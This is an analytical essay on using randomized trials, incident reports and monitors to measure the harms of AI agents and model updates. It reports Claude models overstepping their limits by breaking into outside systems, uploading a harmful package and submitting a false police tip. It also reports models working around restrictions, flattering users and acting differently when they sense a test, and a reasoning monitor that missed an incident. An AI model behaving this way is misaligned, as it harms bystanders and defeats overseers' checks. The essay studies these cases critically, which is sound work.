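Effect sizes are likely to go out of date first. METR's two experiments with developers found an apparent slowdown and then, less than a year later, an apparent speed-up, though the later data are unreliable.

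Findings about the organization around the AI may last longer than findings about the AI itself. Suppose a change to a program takes six hours to write and two hours to review, and a trial finds that AI halves the writing time, which cuts the total from eight hours to five. If a later version makes writing ten times as fast as it was without AI, the total falls to 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 hours. The trial could not have predicted that figure. But if the researchers timed the review separately, they would know that faster writing alone cannot bring the total below two hours. Chen and Stratton's finding that colleagues took longer to review code written with agents suggests that review may become a bigger obstacle. A later version might also do the reviewing, and then the two-hour limit would be out of date too.

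How people respond to advice is probably somewhere in between. Clinicians in Kenya often disregarded good advice, and a better model would not by itself give them more time or more drugs. But an update can change how often the tool warns people and how often they see it make mistakes, which in Raji and Liu's models affects how they respond. A more accurate version could then give better advice and also lead people to follow more of it. If an update only makes the advice sound more convincing, people may follow more bad advice.

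Researchers can partly check whether a result still holds after a model update without running a new trial. If a hospital's doctors open the new version as often as the old one and override it at a similar rate, earlier findings about their behaviour are more likely to still apply.

### Four ways to keep up, and what they cost

A fixed-version trial keeps the same model throughout, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. This design gives a result that is easy to interpret, and it suits a medical device that hospitals will use unchanged for years. But results for an agent go out of date quickly, and participants may have to keep using a version known to be worse than the new one.

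In a standing trial, an organization keeps a small, randomly chosen group without the AI indefinitely and adds new versions to the trial as they appear. Opower's utilities did something similar by withholding the letters from a random group of customers at nearly every site. Withholding a letter about electricity does little harm, but it is harder to justify withholding a medical tool that seems to save lives.

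Frequent updates also leave little data on each version. The invented sepsis trial needed about 6,400 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point fall in the death rate. If a hospital treats that many patients in a year and the vendor replaces the model every four months, the chance of detecting the same effect for any one version is about 37%. Researchers can combine data from all the versions to get a more precise estimate, but to apply it to the latest version they must assume that the versions have similar effects.

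Medicine has a more elaborate model, the adaptive platform trial, in which researchers can add and drop treatments under a single set of rules. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested a series of COVID-19 treatments this way. The treatments can share a comparison group, so the trial needs fewer participants. Testing three AI tools in separate trials, each with 1,000 patients using the tool and 1,000 without it, would take 6,000 patients. With a shared comparison group, it would take 4,000.

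The saving depends on running the treatments at the same time. Versions of an AI model mostly replace one another, and comparing this year's patients with last year's comparison group would make the trial a before-and-after study. The outcome must also be known quickly. RECOVERY's main outcome was death within 28 days, whereas MASAI needed two years to count interval cancers, long enough for a vendor to replace its software several times. Testing many versions produces false successes too. If ten useless versions are tested independently at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference.

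Testing an update can take far fewer patients if the trial re-tests only what the update changes. Suppose 8% of patients die with the old version of an alert and 7% would die with the new one. An ordinary trial would need about 22,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the hospital could run both versions on every patient and randomize only those for whom they disagree. If they disagree about 10% of patients, the 1-point difference overall must come from a 10-point difference in this group, say from 15% to 5%. Detecting that takes about 280 patients, and the hospital could find them by running both versions on about 2,800.

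This shortcut assumes that the update affects patients only by changing the recommendation, so it would miss a change in how much doctors trust the tool. It also works poorly for language models, which may word their advice differently for every patient, and for agents, because one different step can change everything that follows.

### Rules for updating medical AI

Regulators have had to decide how much of this testing to require when a medical device changes. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can include a plan for future updates in its original application to sell an AI device. The plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their likely impact. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time.

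The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) reports that the FDA issued a version of this guidance in December 2024. The August 2025 document replaced it and covers all three of the agency's main routes to market for devices. It also explains which changes still require a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Another law firm, Knobbe Martens, quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

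The arrangement lets patients benefit from improvements sooner and makes companies decide in advance how they will check an update. But a company can validate a model by measuring its accuracy on test cases, which does not show whether doctors will respond to the new version as they did to the old one. Most devices have no earlier result to preserve, because researchers have tested hardly any of them for their effect on patients' health, as Shroff found.

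Advance plans also work better when a company controls the model its product uses. If it retrains its own image-reading model, for example, it can specify what it will change and how well the new version must perform. But a company that builds a tool on another firm's language model, as Penda did with GPT-4o, may not know when that model will change or what the change will do.

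## Can a trial show that an AI agent is safe?

An AI agent that completes 10,000 tasks in a field trial without harming anyone may still have a rate of harm above zero. If it causes harm with probability p on each task, independently of the others, the chance of no harm in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm after 10,000 harmless tasks is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent handling a million tasks a month would cause harm about 300 times a month. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million tasks without harm.

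Few trials come close to that. The agent in Alibaba's trial handled 11,069 chats, so even if none had led to serious harm, the true rate could still have been one serious harm in every 3,700 chats.

Comparing two rare rates also takes a lot of data. Suppose workers make a serious mistake in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and an agent makes one in 2 of every 10,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial needs

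tasks per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000.

The result would depend on about 24 mistakes in one group and 47 in the other. If the trial randomized customers who each brought 1,000 tasks, a correlation of only 0.001 between tasks from the same customer would double the number of tasks required.

These figures also assume that somebody notices every harm. If people notice only one in five, the upper limit on the harm rate after a trial with no recorded harms rises from 3/n to 15/n.

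### When every copy has the same flaw

Thousands of copies of an AI agent may all run on the same model, so whatever makes one copy fail can make the others fail too, whereas a company's employees mostly make different mistakes at different times.

Two agents could each handle 10,000 tasks a day and fail, on average, in 1 of every 10,000, but with very different patterns of failure. The first fails about once a day. The second fails every task on one day in 10,000, when something triggers a flaw, perhaps a change to a widely used website. In a trial lasting 100 days and a million tasks, the first agent would fail about 100 times, while the second would have a 99% chance of a perfect record. For the second agent, the trial contains only 100 observations, one per day, so a perfect record would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 3% of days. Running more copies in parallel would not lower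 that limit.

Real failures have clustered in this way. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it open. The incidents involved seven runs, four of which were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same target. One outside partner had built all the exercises, so counting the runs as seven independent failures would be misleading.

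Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Badly worded questions or wrong answer keys may explain some of this agreement, but probably not all of it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is.

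The same problem appears in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures had been independent. Combining five programs by majority vote achieved less than half of the gain in reliability expected under independence. For example, if each program failed 10% of the time, a majority vote of five independent programs would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. With less than half of that gain, the vote would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

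This matters for companies that use a second model to check an agent's work. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous error in 1% of tasks, and the checker misses 10% of errors in general but half of this agent's errors, because it would have made them too. Dangerous errors would then go undetected in 5 tasks per 1,000, rather than the 1 in 1,000 expected from the checker's general miss rate.

### Harms common enough to count

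Randomized trials are good at detecting harms that happen often. If an AI financial assistant raised the share of users who paid an avoidable fee from 2% to 3%, a trial with about 3,800 users per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Unauthorized actions can also be common enough to study, at least under unusual conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 35%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a trial would need about 185 runs per group to detect a safeguard that halved the rate of such actions. Because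 the 21% comes from repeated runs of a security exercise, it cannot be used to estimate the rate in ordinary office work.

Testing a safeguard is often more useful than estimating a rate. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorized action in 1% of its tasks, and a company wants to know whether requiring a person's approval for certain steps would halve that rate. The company could randomly choose which tasks require approval, and it would need about 4,700 tasks in each group. If the agent took such actions in only 1 of 10,000 tasks, the company would need about 470,000 per group. It could instead count attempts, such as requests for files the agent has no permission to open, which are more frequent than completed violations. But attempts are a surrogate outcome, and a safeguard might reduce them without reducing the worst violations.

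A company can also test a safeguard by replaying old incidents to see what it would have blocked. When Anthropic did this with its September cases, it found that the filters on one of its released models would have stopped all three incidents it had studied in depth, and that a different set of filters would have stopped two. But a replay cannot show what the agent would do after being blocked. Anthropic described most of the behaviour in a later report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Only an experiment in which the safeguard really blocks some actions can measure whether the agent then tries another route.

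A randomized trial can also test whether AI helps beginners do hazardous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group (p = 0.76).

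That amounts to four and five people. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work turned out to be much harder than they expected. The models are also well over a year old, so the result is poor evidence about what beginners could do with current ones.

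### Catastrophes and bystanders

The average result of a trial can look good even when the agent does more harm than good, because the trial may not include rare, large losses. Suppose an agent saves a company $1 per task but causes a $10 million loss once in every million tasks. The expected loss is $10 per task. A trial with 100,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of including no such loss, and the measured gain would then be $1 per task with a narrow margin of error. A trial also cannot provide the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

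Trials can also easily miss harm that an agent does to bystanders, because they usually follow the people who receive the treatment. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks that it had made up for randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in their records, marked as spam. A trial that measured task completion would have counted the submitted form as a success.

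The false tip became public alongside Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The report groups the cases of unintended model actions into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing restricted data, and getting around limits on Claude's own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had identified had minimal impact. That is plausible, but it covers only the identified cases, and the company's searches have missed cases before.

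One of the four security incidents in the September assessment happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

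Finding all four incidents is reassuring but weak evidence that the scan misses little. A scan that caught only half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The reviewer was also a Claude model, which may have shared some blind spots with the models it reviewed.

To measure harm to bystanders, researchers would have to trace the agent's actions to the people they affect. They could take a random sample of the forms, messages and payments that agents send and ask the recipients what happened. Asking the same of people who dealt with human workers would show whether agents cause more trouble, although recipients might not know about every problem.

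### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

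OpenAI had run a randomized test before releasing the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives promising updates to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried this update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

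The problem was what the A/B test measured, so a larger test would not have helped. People often like being agreed with, so a flattering model can earn good ratings while giving bad advice. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for this update, so it was judging the update partly by the kind of feedback it had trained the model to attract.

The harm may also appear only after the user has approved of the response. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that quitting their job is a brave idea, then quit and regret it three months later. A trial could detect such harm if it asked users about their decisions after several months, but a company that updates its model every few weeks has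 little reason to wait that long for results.

OpenAI had tested several changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 versions, so it is more practical to test the final version again and have people review its conversations blind. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

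### Models that notice a test

A safety test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from the company's behavioural tests, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of being tested had affected something the model chose to do, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

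These figures do not show whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports little about the direction or size of the effect. Some evidence suggests that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, behaved better under scrutiny. Upstox, an Indian financial news site, quotes an Anthropic report that found a "moderate effect" and says that the model generally became more compliant when it suspected a test.

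The September incidents suggest that the opposite can happen too. Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value but later decided that it should not have. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So it is unclear how much the model's stated belief explains its behaviour.

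In a field trial, the agent does real work in both groups, so there may be nothing to mark it as a test. This advantage disappears if researchers plant temptations that look artificial. Researchers can also study test awareness directly by randomly choosing whether a task includes signs of a test, then comparing the model's behavior with and without them. This measures only the effect of signs that researchers know about, and the model may be responding to others.

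### Releasing an agent in stages

Companies can build randomization into a release in several ways, which answer different questions:

| Design | What chance decides | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Who gets the new version first | Fairly common harms that appear quickly | Misses slow harms and flaws that nothing has yet set off |
| Randomized safeguards | Which tasks or users get an extra check | Whether the check reduces harm | Does not compare the agent with having no agent |
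| Holdback group | Who keeps the old version, or goes without the agent | Slow harms to users | People may use another AI instead |

In a staged release, a company might give a new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. It should choose the first group at random, because volunteers for early access may be more experienced or more forgiving than later users.

The company should decide in advance what would make it stop. Suppose the old version causes serious harm in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and the first stage of the new one covers 50,000 tasks. If the new version is just as harmful, it should cause serious harm about five times. A rule to stop at ten or more harms would halt such a version about 3% of the time. It would halt a version twice as harmful about 54% of the time, and one three times as harmful about 93% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more bad versions but also raise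 more false alarms. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only delays an update by a week, but not if the update fixes something dangerous.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Checking the data five times during a trial, each time with the usual 5% threshold, gives about a 14% chance of at least one. Medical safety boards handle this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. They can also stop a trial immediately after a single terrible event, and a company releasing an agent should have the same option.

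Randomizing a safeguard avoids the problem METR had with developers who refused to work without AI, because everyone keeps the agent. The ethical objections are also weaker if the company keeps its existing protections and randomizes only an additional one. But the results may not last, since a more capable agent could find ways around a check that stopped its predecessor. The trial must also record violations in the same way for both groups. Otherwise, a safeguard that includes better monitoring could appear to increase violations because it detects more of them.

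Holdback groups take the longest of the three designs to give results, but only they could show what months of flattery do to users. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 would have been 500,000 people, far more than a trial would need to detect harms that affect one user in a hundred. If there is spillover, the company would have to hold back whole towns or markets.

### What incident reports and pre-release tests add

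Pre-release tests can reach dangerous situations that a field trial would almost never encounter. The rate of harm in use is

rate of harm = share of tasks with a dangerous situation × chance of harm in that situation.

If such a situation arises in 1 of 10,000 tasks, a developer can create 1,000 examples of it and test the agent on them. If none leads to harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.3% per situation, or 3 in 10 million tasks overall. A field trial would need 10 million tasks without harm to establish the same limit. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". This calculation works only if the developer has thought of the situation, knows roughly how common it is and has made the examples realistic enough.

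Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the September incidents. The company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so it is less clear that the lower rate is progress.

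Making tests safer can make them less realistic. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders such as the Philadelphia police, but a copy of the web may give a model more clues that it is in a test.

Monitoring covers the agent's ordinary work after release, including situations that nobody thought to test. But a monitor can fail for the same reasons as the agent. Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

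Incident reports show that a failure is possible and often how it happened, which is how Anthropic knew what new test to build. They are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that publishes more incidents may simply be looking harder. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks its models had performed and how carefully anyone had searched.

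### Who agreed to take part?

Participants in the laboratory trial gave written consent, received pay and could leave without losing what they had earned. Consent was easy to obtain because the researchers were studying the same people who used the AI.

Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their consent, in a study that became public in April 2025. For several months, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, to test how persuasive the comments were. They did not tell the forum's members, even though its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some comments were written as if by invented people with invented experiences, including a trauma counsellor, and some used guesses about the personal characteristics of the person they were replying to. After the moderators revealed the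 experiment and members protested, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

The researchers had a scientific reason for secrecy, since people who know they are arguing with an AI may respond differently. But they could have recruited volunteers who agreed that some replies they saw over the next few months might come from an AI. That would probably have made people more suspicious and the results less realistic, but it seems better than deceiving people about personal matters on a forum they had joined to talk to each other.

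Asking every user for separate consent to every A/B test is less realistic, and companies usually rely on their terms of service. This is defensible when the company would otherwise release the update to everyone at once, because the test exposes a random 1% of users to a risk that all users would have faced. The argument does not cover the Zurich experiment, which exposed the forum's members to a deception they would not otherwise have faced. It is also weak for a trial that removes a working safeguard from some users or tests an update the company already suspects is harmful.

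An agent that can act on the open internet can affect people who never agreed to its use. The Philadelphia police could not have agreed to receive a false tip, and the organizations affected by the UK institute's exercise did not know it was taking place. Users' consent is therefore not enough. Researchers also need to limit what the agent can reach, tell outsiders quickly when something goes wrong, and repair the damage.
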